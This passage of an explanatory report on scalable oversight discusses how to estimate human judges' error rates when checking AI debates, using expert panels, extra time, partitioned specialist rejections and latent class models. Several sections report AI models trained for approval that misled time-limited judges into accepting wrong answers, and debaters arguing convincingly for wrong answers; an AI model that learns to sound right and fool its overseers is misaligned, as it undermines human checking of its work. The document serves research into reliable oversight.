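The members' initial beliefs made a much larger difference. A group's weighted vote after the debate was right 86.1% of the time if most members had begun with a true general belief about the technology, but only 44.4% of the time if most had begun with a false one. Adding more people with the same false belief would probably make such a group less accurate, as the theorem predicts for judges who are right less than half of the time. A team of physicists answering questions about the aether in 1880 would have had the same problem, because most physicists then wrongly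 believed it existed.

### Discussion

Unlike voting, discussion lets one member point out a fact that the others have missed. It also lets a confident or senior member persuade the others to accept a mistake. In the 2013 review, 51 panels decided together and 17 combined separate verdicts, but Bertens and colleagues did not find enough evidence to say which method is more accurate.

In the best-known result in favour of discussion, *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) found that one minute of discussion in small groups was enough to make people's combined answers more accurate than their independent ones. Research on the wisdom of crowds has mostly concerned numerical estimates and forecasts, though, and a group that disagrees about a number can settle on one in between, which isn't possible when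 the group must choose between two answers.

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, participants who had read a debate between AI systems then discussed it for three to ten minutes in small online groups, where a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. The share who were right went from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it, a difference of one person in 127, but their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 on a 100-point scale. An experimenter therefore shouldn't treat a team's greater confidence after a meeting as evidence that its answer is better.

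Carro and colleagues also ran discussions among AI judges, after instructing some of them to hold a false general belief. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge who was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in holding the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models with different demographic profiles, lone judges gave up the right answer less often (18.7%) than they switched from the wrong answer to the right one (25.8%). Requiring the single-model panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

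The human discussions did not show this asymmetry, since seven people changed from a right answer to a wrong one and six changed from wrong to right. The AI judges held false beliefs because they were instructed to, which is a poor model of how a specialist comes to be wrong. Still, when a team reports only its final decision, it is easy to miss that a minority was right. The experimenter can guard against this by recording every member's answer and reasons before the meeting, and every answer again afterwards. She should decide in advance whether the vote or the discussed answer will be the reference, because otherwise she could pick whichever agrees better with the judge.

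### Ties and remaining doubt

An odd number of members prevents ties only if there are two possible answers and everybody votes. Teams therefore need a rule for cases they can't settle. In the 2013 review, only 29 of the 81 studies reported how they handled disagreements. Some brought in another expert or more information, and a few took a vote. One study of cardiovascular disease counted the disease as absent whenever the team disagreed. Under that rule, a judge who correctly diagnoses the disease in a disputed case is marked wrong.

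Even a unanimous team may be unsure. Kellerhuis and colleagues found that only 5% of studies recorded how much doubt remained about each patient. The others recorded only the panel's verdict, so a diagnosis that the experts thought barely more likely than not counted as much as a certain one. *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias* (2019), another simulation, found that making panels give yes-or-no verdicts when they were unsure distorted the estimated accuracy of the new test.

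One scenario from *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* shows how the distortion arises. In it, 40% of patients have the disease, the panel uses four tests that are each right 70% of the time, and it diagnoses the disease whenever its probability is above 20%. Two positive tests are enough to pass that threshold, so about 36% of the patients the panel calls ill are healthy. A new test that is right 75% of the time correctly identifies most of these patients as healthy, but the researchers count each of these correct results as a missed case. The test therefore appears to catch only 57% of cases by calculation, and 59% in the simulation, which also included differences between experts. Raising the threshold to 50% increases the calculated figure to 67%, still well below the true 75%.

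The experimenter can keep more of the information by asking the team for a probability with each answer. Suppose the team answers 1,000 questions and is 99% sure on 800 of them, 80% sure on 150 and 55% sure on 50. If those probabilities are accurate, its expected number of mistakes is

800 × 1% + 150 × 20% + 50 × 45% = 60.5

so the reference's error rate, r, is about 6%. Someone who saw only the verdicts might have taken the team to be infallible and blamed the judge for all 60 or so disagreements that the team's own mistakes can cause. The calculation also shows where better evidence would help most, since the 200 doubtful questions account for 87% of the expected mistakes.

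The team's probabilities are also estimates and need checking on seed questions. In the simulation, including one overconfident expert reduced the average error in some settings but nearly doubled the largest error. If the whole team is 99% sure of something false, the 1% doubt it reports will greatly understate r.

Replacing verdicts with probabilities when marking the judge does not solve the problem. Suppose the team gives a 70% chance of "yes" to each of 100 questions, and the right answer is "yes" for 70 of them. A perfect judge disagrees with the team's forced verdict of "yes" on the other 30. If the experimenter counts 0.3 of an error for each "yes" and 0.7 for each "no", the judge's total is 70 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.7, or 42 errors. This marking is harsher because it assumes that the judge knows nothing beyond what the team knows. The 2019 simulation does not settle whether probabilities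 reduce the bias in practice. Probabilities are more useful for estimating r and for deciding which questions need more work.

### When each specialist knows only one field

Some questions cross so many fields that no specialist can answer them, but each may be able to rule out some answers. A cardiologist might be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such rejections to estimate an AI system's accuracy, and the same calculation applies to a human judge.

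Each question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist's field. The experimenter picks one of the K specialists at random for each question and asks whether the correct answer lies in that specialist's field. If the specialist says no, the experimenter rules out that option and checks whether the judge had chosen it.

A correct rejection can never rule out a right answer. If the judge's answer is wrong, it is one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the randomly chosen rejection rules out exactly that option with probability 1/(K − 1). Writing c for the share of rejections that rule out the judge's answer, we get c = e/(K − 1), and so

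e = (K − 1) · c

Yin and colleagues state the same result in terms of accuracy, A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q = 1 − c. If there are five options and 15 of 600 rejections rule out the judge's answer, c is 2.5%, and we can estimate the judge's error rate at about 10% without knowing the right answer to any of the 600 questions.

The 95% margin of error around that 10% is about five percentage points, compared with 2.4 if the experimenter had the right answers to 600 questions. To match the precision of n right answers, she needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rejections, or about 4.3 times as many in this example. When specialists say yes, they also supply some complete answers, and Yin and colleagues give formulas for combining the two kinds of evidence.

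The estimate is right on average only if every question has exactly one correct answer among the options, the specialist is chosen at random, and the rejections are correct. If an organiser instead sends each question to the specialist who seems most relevant, that specialist's field is more likely to contain the judge's answer. The specialist then rejects that answer more often, and the estimate comes out too high.

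Mistaken rejections also raise the estimated error rate. If specialists wrongly reject the right answer 5% of the time when it lies in their field, a perfect judge choosing among five options appears to be wrong on about 4.9% of questions. A safety argument that requires an error rate below 5% would then have almost no room for the judge's actual mistakes.

Yin and colleagues have not yet tested the method with real specialists. They generated the rejections from existing answer keys, so every rejection was correct. On abstracts of medical papers, the estimate of an AI system's accuracy from rejections was 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary marking. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries, the estimates were 10.8% and 19.4%, and the one from rejections had a standard deviation of more than 16 percentage points. The method therefore works best with few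 options, many questions and a fairly accurate judge.

This method also requires someone to turn the question into a list of options that match the experts' specialties. Yin and colleagues suggest software debugging as a natural case, because the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault lies there. Writing such a list would be harder for a question such as whether an experiment shows that an AI system is honest, because a statistician and a psychologist may each find a different problem with the same answer.

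The most dangerous mistake is a specialist accepting a wrong answer in her own field. If specialists accept half of the judge's wrong answers when asked about them, the measured error rate will be roughly half his real one. Debaters would cause this mistake if they learned to argue for wrong answers in ways that convince even the relevant specialist.

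## Giving judges more time

An experimenter who can't afford an expert team can give ordinary judges more time and count how many of their answers change. This can be done even when nobody knows the right answers. But the count may not match the number of mistakes, because a judge may use the extra time to correct a mistake, talk herself out of a right answer, or collect more reasons for a wrong one.

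### Errors that time can remove

A judge who misreads a table, skips an appendix or stops halfway through a calculation will often fix the mistake if she has another hour. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell expect quick answers to reflect mainly fast, intuitive judgment, and they want to capture slow deliberation as well.

Time helps less if the judge lacks knowledge. A judge who has never heard of subgroup searches can reread a study that relied on one and still approve it. She might learn about them if she is allowed to search the literature, so the experimenter has to specify what judges can do with the extra time. False beliefs are harder to fix, because a judge who is sure of something has little reason to look it up. More time may even worsen motivated reasoning, in which people look for arguments that favour the answer they already prefer.

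Sometimes the missing knowledge is about other people. Irving and Askell give the example of a trust game, in which one player hands over money and another decides how much to return. The right amount may depend on what the players' community considers fair, and an outsider can't work that out by thinking longer.

### Assigning time at random

The experimenter should assign time limits at random. If judges decide how long to take, they will probably spend longest on the hardest questions, and slow answers may then look worse than quick ones even if the extra time helped.

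Suppose one group of judges gets ten minutes per question and another gets an hour. The difference between their error rates is the effect of the extra time. A third group answers after ten minutes and then has 50 more minutes to revise. The third group shows which answers change, but people who have committed to an answer may defend it, so their final answers may be worse than those of judges who had an hour from the start. All the judges work alone, because discussion would also affect their answers.

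Let c be the share of all answers that the revising judges correct and b the share that they spoil by replacing a right answer with a wrong one. On yes-or-no questions,

share of answers changed = c + b

fall in the error rate = c − b

The same number of changes can therefore accompany very different results.

| Corrected (c) | Spoiled (b) | Changed | Effect on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 14% | Falls by 6 points |
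| 7% | 7% | 14% | None |
| 4% | 10% | 14% | Rises by 6 points |

The result in the middle row can occur without any reflection. A judge who slips at random on 7.6% of questions, independently each time, will change about 14% of her answers if she answers everything twice. The experimenter should therefore have some judges answer twice with ten minutes each time, to find out how many changes come from inconsistency alone.

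Without known answers, the experimenter sees only that 14% of the answers changed. She needs seed questions to find out how many of the changes were corrections, and she needs plenty of them. With 100 seed questions, ten corrections and four spoiled answers could easily be luck, since 14 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 18% of the time. With 400 questions, 40 corrections and 16 spoiled answers would be strong evidence that the extra time helped.

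Suppose judges then change 12% of their answers to open questions. If the proportion of corrections is the same as on the seed questions, the error rate falls by 12% × (10 − 4)/14, or about five percentage points. But this estimate doesn't measure how many errors remain, because the changes don't include answers that were wrong at the start and still wrong an hour later. The longer procedure is only one in a series of increasingly demanding procedures, and its error rate is also unknown.

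Money spent on extra time could also be spent on other things, such as more judges. If a judge errs on 20% of questions with ten minutes per question and 15% with thirty, the majority vote of three independent judges with ten minutes each would err on only 10.4%. If the errors come from a shared false belief, neither more time nor more judges will help much. AISI lists as an open question whether more time to reflect helps or hurts when raters train an AI system, since slower raters produce less training data. It also asks whether people can learn how much time to spend on each choice, and cites research suggesting that both very easy and very hard choices are best made quickly.

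### Experiments on time and effort

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They asked 393 people to play a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents of varying reliability and write an essay defending their decision. Some had no AI help, and others could use a chatbot throughout, only in the first third of the time, or only in the last third. Afterwards, all participants rated the documents and judged whether eight factual statements were right or wrong.

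| Measure | No chatbot, 10 min | No chatbot, 30 min | Chatbot throughout, 10 min | Chatbot throughout, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Statements judged correctly | 50.0% | 57.9% | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| Documents rated correctly | 36.9% | 45.3% | 34.1% | 39.5% |
| Gap between arguments for and against | 2.49 | 4.41 | 2.63 | 3.34 |

Tripling the time reduced the error rate on factual statements from 50% to about 42% for people working alone, with "I don't know" counted as an error. The essay score, which mostly counts valid arguments, rose by three points without the chatbot but by only 1.2 with it. An experimenter who tests time budgets without AI help may therefore overestimate how much extra time will help judges who use AI.

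The last row measures one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for the proposal and the number against it. This difference can grow just because people write more arguments, and people working alone wrote 5.12 on average when given 30 minutes, compared with 3.03 when given 10. As a share of all their arguments, the difference hardly changed, from about 82% to 86%. Zhi and colleagues suggest that long independent thinking can entrench one-sided reasoning, but it is safer to conclude that the extra time did not make people more balanced.

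Late access to the chatbot did seem to help with this. With 30 minutes, people who could use it only at the end wrote about as many arguments as people working alone, but the gap was 3.42 instead of 4.41. Eight of them had argued only against the proposal and then added arguments in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. New arguments from outside may therefore reduce one-sidedness more than another 20 minutes of thinking alone. Zhi and colleagues clearly say that they assigned chatbot access at random but are less clear about whether they assigned the time limits that way, so differences between the people in the two time groups may explain part of the effect.

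An experimenter can also pay judges to take more care. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), online workers checked whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. Some could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. These workers took longer. On the sentences about which an AI fact-checker was least confident, their error rate was 31.1%, compared with 32.7% for workers not offered the bonus, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

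The bonus may have had opposite effects on different sentences. On sentences that the AI fact-checker had judged wrongly, which were also harder for people, workers with the bonus erred 32.9% of the time, compared with 38.6% without it. The overall result implies that the error rate on the other sentences rose slightly with the bonus, from 28.7% to about 30%. The improvement on the harder sentences only just reached statistical significance, so the result needs replicating.

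Better information and practice made more difference than the bonus. Workers who saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, had an error rate of 26.7%. In a later round, workers who had more practice and no AI help got 25.9% of the same sentences wrong. Every form of AI help that *Human-AI Complementarity* tested made people slower, but only the search results with quotations made them significantly more accurate. The time someone spends on a question is therefore a poor measure of how well they have checked it.

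People can also become faster and more accurate at the same time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool on court cases where the person being sued never responded. For each legal requirement, reviewers with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26% faster. These figures imply that the error rate fell from roughly 12% to 6%. If the unaided reviewers mainly had trouble finding the relevant passage, extra time might also have made them more accurate, but the tool found the passage in seconds.

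### Time-limited judges of AI answers

In Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment, judges erred more often after the AI models were trained for approval. The judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Three to five people with no time limit had set the answer key for the reading questions, so on those questions the experiment compared hurried judges with people who could take as long as they needed.

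Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so we don't know how many errors another ten minutes would have removed. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the models were trained. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Less effort can't explain that rise. The programmers were already close to their ten-minute limit, so a longer one might have helped.

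Later work has cast doubt on the cause of the rise. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the AI's answers during training, did not see the story at all. An AI model trained this way can learn to sound right but not to answer correctly.

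When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, accuracy fell back to near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the cuts alone can't explain that pattern. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the human study.

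Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training for approval would raise judges' error rates by as much as Wen and colleagues reported. It does not affect the finding that human judges who had three minutes accepted many wrong answers from those models.

More recent evaluations still limit people's time. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asked evaluators of AI-written legal work to spend at most 20 minutes on each evaluation, even if they felt they needed longer. Some evaluations involved documents of over 100 pages, which evaluators could skim. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI systems on freelance projects, set limits of 20 or 30 minutes on the grounds that AI work often contained glaring errors that people could spot quickly. It predicted that evaluators would need more time as the work improved.

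### Wrongful death sentences

Reviewers sometimes look for errors in decisions for years, but stop early on some of them. The best-known attempt to estimate an error rate from reviews like these is *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, by Samuel Gross and colleagues (2014), which covers 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States between 1973 and 2004. By the end of 2004, the authorities had exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6%.

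Gross and colleagues thought this figure was too low, because lawyers and courts examine a case intensely only while the prisoner may still be executed. That scrutiny ended early for many prisoners. The state had executed 943 of them, and 298 had died of other causes. Another 2,675 had left death row but stayed in prison, usually with life sentences, which attract far less attention. The remaining 3,449 were still on death row, some for only a few years.

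Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early, can allow for this. For each year t after the sentence, the analyst counts only the prisoners still under threat of execution and calculates the share hₜ whom the authorities exonerate that year. The estimated probability of exoneration within T years, if everyone stayed under threat, is

P(T) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T)

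The same calculation would work for an AI company that audits its approved experiments for as long as it uses their results. Suppose it approved 1,000. In the first year, auditors find errors in 10, and the company stops using 390 others. In the second year, they find errors in 6 of the remaining 600, and the company stops using 294 more. In the third year, they find errors in 3 of the last 300. The auditors have found errors in 1.9% of the 1,000, but each year they found errors in 1% of the experiments they were still checking. The formula gives 1 − 0.99³, or about 3.0%.

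For the death sentences, the estimate after 21 years was 4.1% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%), about two and a half times the raw figure of 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that prisoners who left death row would otherwise have been exonerated at the same rate as those who stayed. This assumption may be wrong, and the error could go either way. If courts and governors try to avoid executing anyone who may be innocent, the executed prisoners were less likely to be innocent than the rest, and the estimate is too high. But the same caution would lead them to move doubtful cases to life sentences, where innocence is less likely to be discovered, making the estimate too low. Nearly three times as many prisoners were moved to life sentences as were executed. Gross and colleagues also expected that some innocent prisoners would never be exonerated, however long they stayed on death row, and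 concluded that 4.1% was conservative.

Critics dispute whether exoneration shows innocence. In a 2006 opinion in *Kansas v. Marsh*, Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia attacked an earlier study by Gross, arguing that lists of exonerated people included some who were probably guilty. If a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, and their cases were spread evenly over the years, the estimate would fall to about 3.7%.

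Even if the estimate is right, it measures only the share of death sentences given to innocent people. It leaves out guilty people whom juries acquitted, so it isn't the error rate of juries, and it may not apply to less serious crimes. An audit of approved experiments would also miss the good ones that reviewers had rejected, and it would count only errors that auditors can recognise. If no auditor knew about subgroup searches, hₜ would be zero for those errors every year, so the formula would return zero for them however long the audit lasted.

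### Reflective equilibrium

Whether a defendant committed a crime has a factual answer, but people have no agreed test of correctness for some other questions, such as how to weigh one person's suffering against another's freedom. For such questions, Irving and Askell use the standard of reflective equilibrium, the answer a person would give with full knowledge, unlimited time and no biases. The philosopher John Rawls used the term for the point where someone has adjusted her principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together.

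With this definition, a judge's error rate is the share of questions on which her answer today differs from the answer she would give at equilibrium. Longer reflection is part of what makes an answer right, so an experimenter could in principle treat a week of thought as a step towards the correct answer, and any changes in her answers during that week as a partial measurement of error.

This works only if reflection settles on one answer. Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for people. They quote the economist Robert Sugden, who rejects the idea that each person has a perfectly rational agent inside, hidden by faulty psychology. If no such agent exists, removing a person's biases may not reveal a single answer. Their conclusion might keep changing or depend on which argument they heard first.

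An experimenter can test for both problems. To look for drift, she can record each judge's answer after an hour, a day, a week and a month. If judges change as many answers in the last three weeks as in the first week, they are not yet close to settling.

The experimenter can test whether judges' conclusions depend on their starting point by randomly assigning which side's argument they read first. Suppose that after a month of reflection, 70% of those who first read the case for "yes" answer "yes", compared with 40% of those who first read the case for "no". At least 30% of judges would then have reached a different conclusion if they had read the arguments in the other order. Because these judges' answers after a month's reflection depend on the reading order, she can't use them as the standard for grading anyone's work. A small difference between the groups would be reassuring, but only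 about the starting points she tested.

If people still disagree at equilibrium, Irving and Askell want an AI system to recognise the disagreement and either choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right or wait while people think further. They believe that doing nothing is usually a safe fallback. A judge who answers "unresolved" may therefore be giving the most useful answer. An experimenter who forces judges to answer yes or no would make their disagreement look like a mistake by some of them.

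### Philosophical errors that surface slowly

Wei Dai worries that people may need far longer than any experiment lasts to discover philosophical mistakes. He sees philosophy as a very slow way of dealing with questions unlike any people have met before. A debate between AI systems could raise such a question, and the judge would then either give a confused answer or need a great deal of time. As examples of slow discovery, Dai cites formal theories of rational decision and of learning from evidence that looked right until people examined them more deeply and found flaws.

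If he is right, a time-budget experiment could make judges seem far more accurate than they are. Suppose judges are wrong on 10% of philosophical questions, and people discover these errors at a steady rate, half of them within 50 years. In one week, they would discover about one error in 3,750. The experimenter would see roughly one corrected answer in 37,500 questions and might conclude that the judges had made almost no errors.

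Dai also thinks that philosophy is path-dependent, because people who accept a wrong idea become hard to talk out of it. He sees the split between analytic and continental philosophy as an example. He hopes that humanity still makes progress over time, but doubts that this progress would survive strong outside pressure, such as AI systems competing to persuade people.

Irving is more optimistic that people can make progress on the hard philosophical problems. He also thinks AI systems could do a lot of good elsewhere even if those problems stay unsolved. He compares this to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works well for most everyday purposes. Physicists noticed its limits long before Einstein and others found better theories. Likewise, a judge may be able to tell that a question lies outside the range where her ideas have been tested, even if she can't answer it. A debater could then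 win by arguing that the available theory does not settle the question, and the judge would not have to guess.

Dai had objected that people can see their philosophical theories fail on some questions but can't say exactly where the theories are right. He thought it would be disastrous for AI systems to rely on judges who answered every physics question with Newton's laws, especially with adversaries around. Irving's answer requires people to know only roughly where a theory holds, such as in the range of cases they have already checked. He accepts that this would restrict what people could safely use AI systems for, since the systems might know a better theory that the judges couldn't verify. The restriction would be intolerable if, for example, people needed that theory to survive a contest between several AI systems. Irving thinks such a situation is less likely than Dai does, but he doesn't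 consider the chance small.

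## Estimating error from disagreement among judges

When several judges answer the same questions separately, their disagreements help show how often each of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, an experimenter can calculate every judge's error rate from the answers alone, without an answer key. But if the judges make the same mistakes, the calculated error rates will be too low, and the experimenter usually can't tell this from the answers.

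### The three-judge formula

Take yes-or-no questions, and assume that each judge is as likely to say "yes" wrongly as to say "no" wrongly. Let p₁ be the accuracy of judge 1, so that her error rate is 1 − p₁, and likewise for the others. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they err independently, their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

It is easier to work with c = 2a − 1, which is 1 for judges who always agree and 0 for judges who agree half of the time. The equation then becomes

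c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Each pair of judges gives one such equation. Multiplying the two that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other judges:

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 82% of questions, and judge 3 agrees with each of them on 74%. Then c is 0.64 for judges 1 and 2, and 0.48 for each of the other two pairs. For judges 1 and 2, the formula gives 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so each has an estimated accuracy of 90%. For judge 3, it gives 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.64, or 0.36, whose square root is 0.6, so her estimated accuracy is 80%. Her estimate is lower because she disagrees with both colleagues more often than they disagree with each other.

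Because the formula gives a square, accuracies of 10% and 90% fit the data equally well. If three judges reversed all their answers, they would agree just as often. The experimenter therefore has to assume that the judges do better than guessing. That assumption would have been wrong for physicists answering questions about the aether in 1880.

Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, derive the same formula for people who do small online tasks, and add confidence intervals. Estimates are less precise without an answer key. With 300 questions, the margin of error around judge 1's 10% error rate is about 4.8 percentage points, compared with 3.4 if the experimenter had a key. To get the same precision without one, the experimenter needs about twice as many questions.

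Joglekar and colleagues tried the method on random trios of people who had compared photographs of athletes, sorted images or graded other students' coursework. The real error rates fell inside the intervals about as often as they should, or more often, except at low confidence levels for the coursework. This was true even though everyone made more mistakes on the harder tasks, which breaks the assumption of independence. For the image-sorting tasks, the researchers took the majority's answer as the correct one, so a mistake that most people made counted as a right answer. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) uses a similar method that gives narrower intervals.

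### When the judges share a mistake

Now suppose all three judges give the same wrong answer on 10% of questions because those questions contain a trap, such as a subgroup search. The judges perform as before on the other 90%. Their agreement rates rise to 83.8%, 76.6% and 76.6%.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the trap | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy with the trap | 81% | 81% | 72% |
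| Formula's estimate with the trap | 91.1% | 91.1% | 82.4% |

The judges' estimated accuracy went up even though they got worse. For judge 1, the formula gives an error rate of about 9%, but the true rate is 19%.

Three judges can't expose this failure, because solving for their three accuracies uses all three agreement rates and leaves none to test the assumption. A fourth judge provides only a weak check. Suppose she is also right on 80% of ordinary questions and falls for the same trap. Using her in place of judge 2 changes the estimate for judge 1 from 91.1% to 90.9%. The two estimates nearly match even though both are about ten points too high.

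The answers would also look the same if the special 10% were very easy questions that all three judges got right. The judges' accuracies would then be 91%, 91% and 82%, close to what the formula gives. So the formula in effect treats unexplained agreement as agreement on the right answer, and an experimenter can't tell from the agreement rates whether judge 1's error rate is 9% or 19%.

### Latent class models

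Real judges are often biased towards one answer. A cautious reviewer might reject 20% of sound studies and approve only 5% of flawed ones. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates separate error rates for each judge, depending on the right answer. For yes-or-no questions, each judge has one error rate when the right answer is yes and another when it is no.

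1. For each question, take the share of judges who said "yes" as a first estimate of the probability that "yes" is right.
2. Use these probabilities as weights to estimate how often "yes" is right overall and how often each judge errs on each kind of question. If seven of ten judges said "yes", the question counts as 0.7 of a "yes" question and 0.3 of a "no" question.
3. Recalculate each question's probability from the judges' answers and their estimated error rates, using Bayes' rule.
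4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the more reliable judges get more influence. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, judges A and B err 10% of the time, and judge C errs 20% of the time. If A and B say "yes" and C says "no", the probability of "yes" is

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 95%

If A says "yes" while B and C say "no", A and B cancel out and the probability of "yes" is 20%.

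Statisticians call this a latent class model, because it sorts the questions into classes that nobody observes. With three judges, the model has seven unknowns: two error rates per judge and the share of questions whose right answer is "yes". Three judges can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies must add to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. Margaret Pepe and Holly Janes derived an explicit solution for three medical tests in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007). They found the estimates reasonable if the tests err independently, but wrote that the estimates "clearly have no basis" otherwise.

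Two judges supply only three independent numbers for five unknowns. In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to estimate error rates with just two judges by having them judge two populations with different rates of "yes" as the right answer. If each judge's error rates are the same in both populations, there are six independent numbers for six unknowns. Intuitively, when nearly all the claims from one source are true, most rejections there are mistakes, and we can see from a source with many false claims how often the judges catch them.

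*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes an application to 411 American trials for burglary and car theft in the 1950s. The trial judge had recorded how he would have decided each case, so the judge and the jury served as the two raters and the two crimes as the two populations. The model estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants, with a standard error of about four percentage points. It also estimated that judges would have convicted no innocent defendants, but the standard error was 40 points, so that estimate is almost worthless. The assumption of equal error rates is also doubtful, since cases differ in difficulty and in the strength of the evidence. In AI oversight, it would fail if reviewers became less watchful when false claims were rare.

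Consensus theory uses a simpler model, in which each judge knows the answers to some share of the questions, called her competence, and guesses on the rest. A judge who is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions has a competence of 80%, which is the quantity 2p − 1 in the three-judge formula. The analyst estimates competence from agreement and gives more weight to the answers of competent judges. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* (1997) tested this on X-rays of elbows and compared the results with what doctors learned from following up the patients. When the raters were highly competent, the theory accurately recovered both their competence and the diagnoses, even if the raters leaned towards one answer. An experimenter who doesn't yet know whether the judges are competent can't count on the same accuracy.

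For questions with N possible answers, Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, gives a formula for raters of equal accuracy p:

p = (1 + √((N − 1)(N·a − 1))) / N

In his example, four raters sort ten cases into four categories, and pairs of raters agree a third of the time. The formula gives an accuracy of 50%. It assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong categories. If raters with 50% accuracy all chose the same wrong category when they erred, they would agree half of the time, and the formula would give an accuracy of 68%. A debater who argues well for one wrong answer would concentrate the raters' errors in this way.

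### When the latent class isn't the truth

A latent class model divides the questions into two groups in the way that best explains the judges' agreement. The experimenter hopes that the groups correspond to the right answers, but the calculation doesn't ensure this. Building on a 1988 result by John Uebersax, Spencer shows that the model's error rates are equal to or lower than the true ones under two fairly general conditions: the judges are not too inaccurate, and within each group their answers don't also depend on the truth.

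Data on three hearing-loss tests in 666 people show how large the gap can be, because the researchers also had a reliable diagnosis.

| Kind of error | Model's estimate | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, first test | 12.9% | 40.1% |
| False alarms, second test | 13.3% | 36.0% |
| False alarms, third test | 31.2% | 53.7% |
| Missed cases, first test | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Missed cases, second test | 23.8% | 37.5% |
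| Missed cases, third test | 10.2% | 24.9% |

Spencer also discusses a survey that asked 954 graduates of the University of Maryland about their worst grades, using three different wordings. According to the university's records, 26.2% of those who had received a D or an F denied it when asked directly. The latent class model estimated 2.1%. This is probably because people who hide or forget a bad grade do so however the question is worded. Their three answers agree, so the model treats them as true. Human judges who make the same mistakes would also agree with each other, and the model would underestimate their errors in the same way.

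These are error rates for each kind of question. The model may also be wrong about how many questions of each kind there are, so its estimate of the overall error rate isn't necessarily too low.

### Models of dependence and partial verification

An analyst can include shared mistakes in the model but has to choose what form they take. One option is to let difficulty vary smoothly, so that every judge does worse on harder questions. Another is to assume a separate group of questions on which the judges always agree. In *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, Albert and Dodd (2004) found that, for medical tests, the wrong choice can bias the estimated error rates and that, in most practical situations, it is hard to tell from the data which choice is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that analysts usually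 can't tell the models apart with ten or fewer tests. Few experimenters will have more than ten judges answer every question.

As a remedy, *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (Albert and Dodd, 2008) proposes establishing the truth for some of the cases and fitting the model to verified and unverified cases together. The analyst can choose the verified cases at random or based on the test results. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, verifying even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

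The trap example shows how a few checks can distinguish two cases that the judges' answers alone cannot, however many questions they answer. The three judges are unanimous on 68.5% of questions whether the special 10% of questions are traps or easy questions. If they are traps, about 15% of the unanimous answers are wrong, and an experimenter who checks 30 of those answers will find four or five mistakes on average. If they are easy questions, only about 0.3% of the unanimous answers are wrong, and the experimenter will probably find no mistakes.

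If nobody knows the right answers, a team with more resources than the judges has to check their work. As in any audit of agreements, the check will miss mistakes that the team also makes.

### Judges and juries

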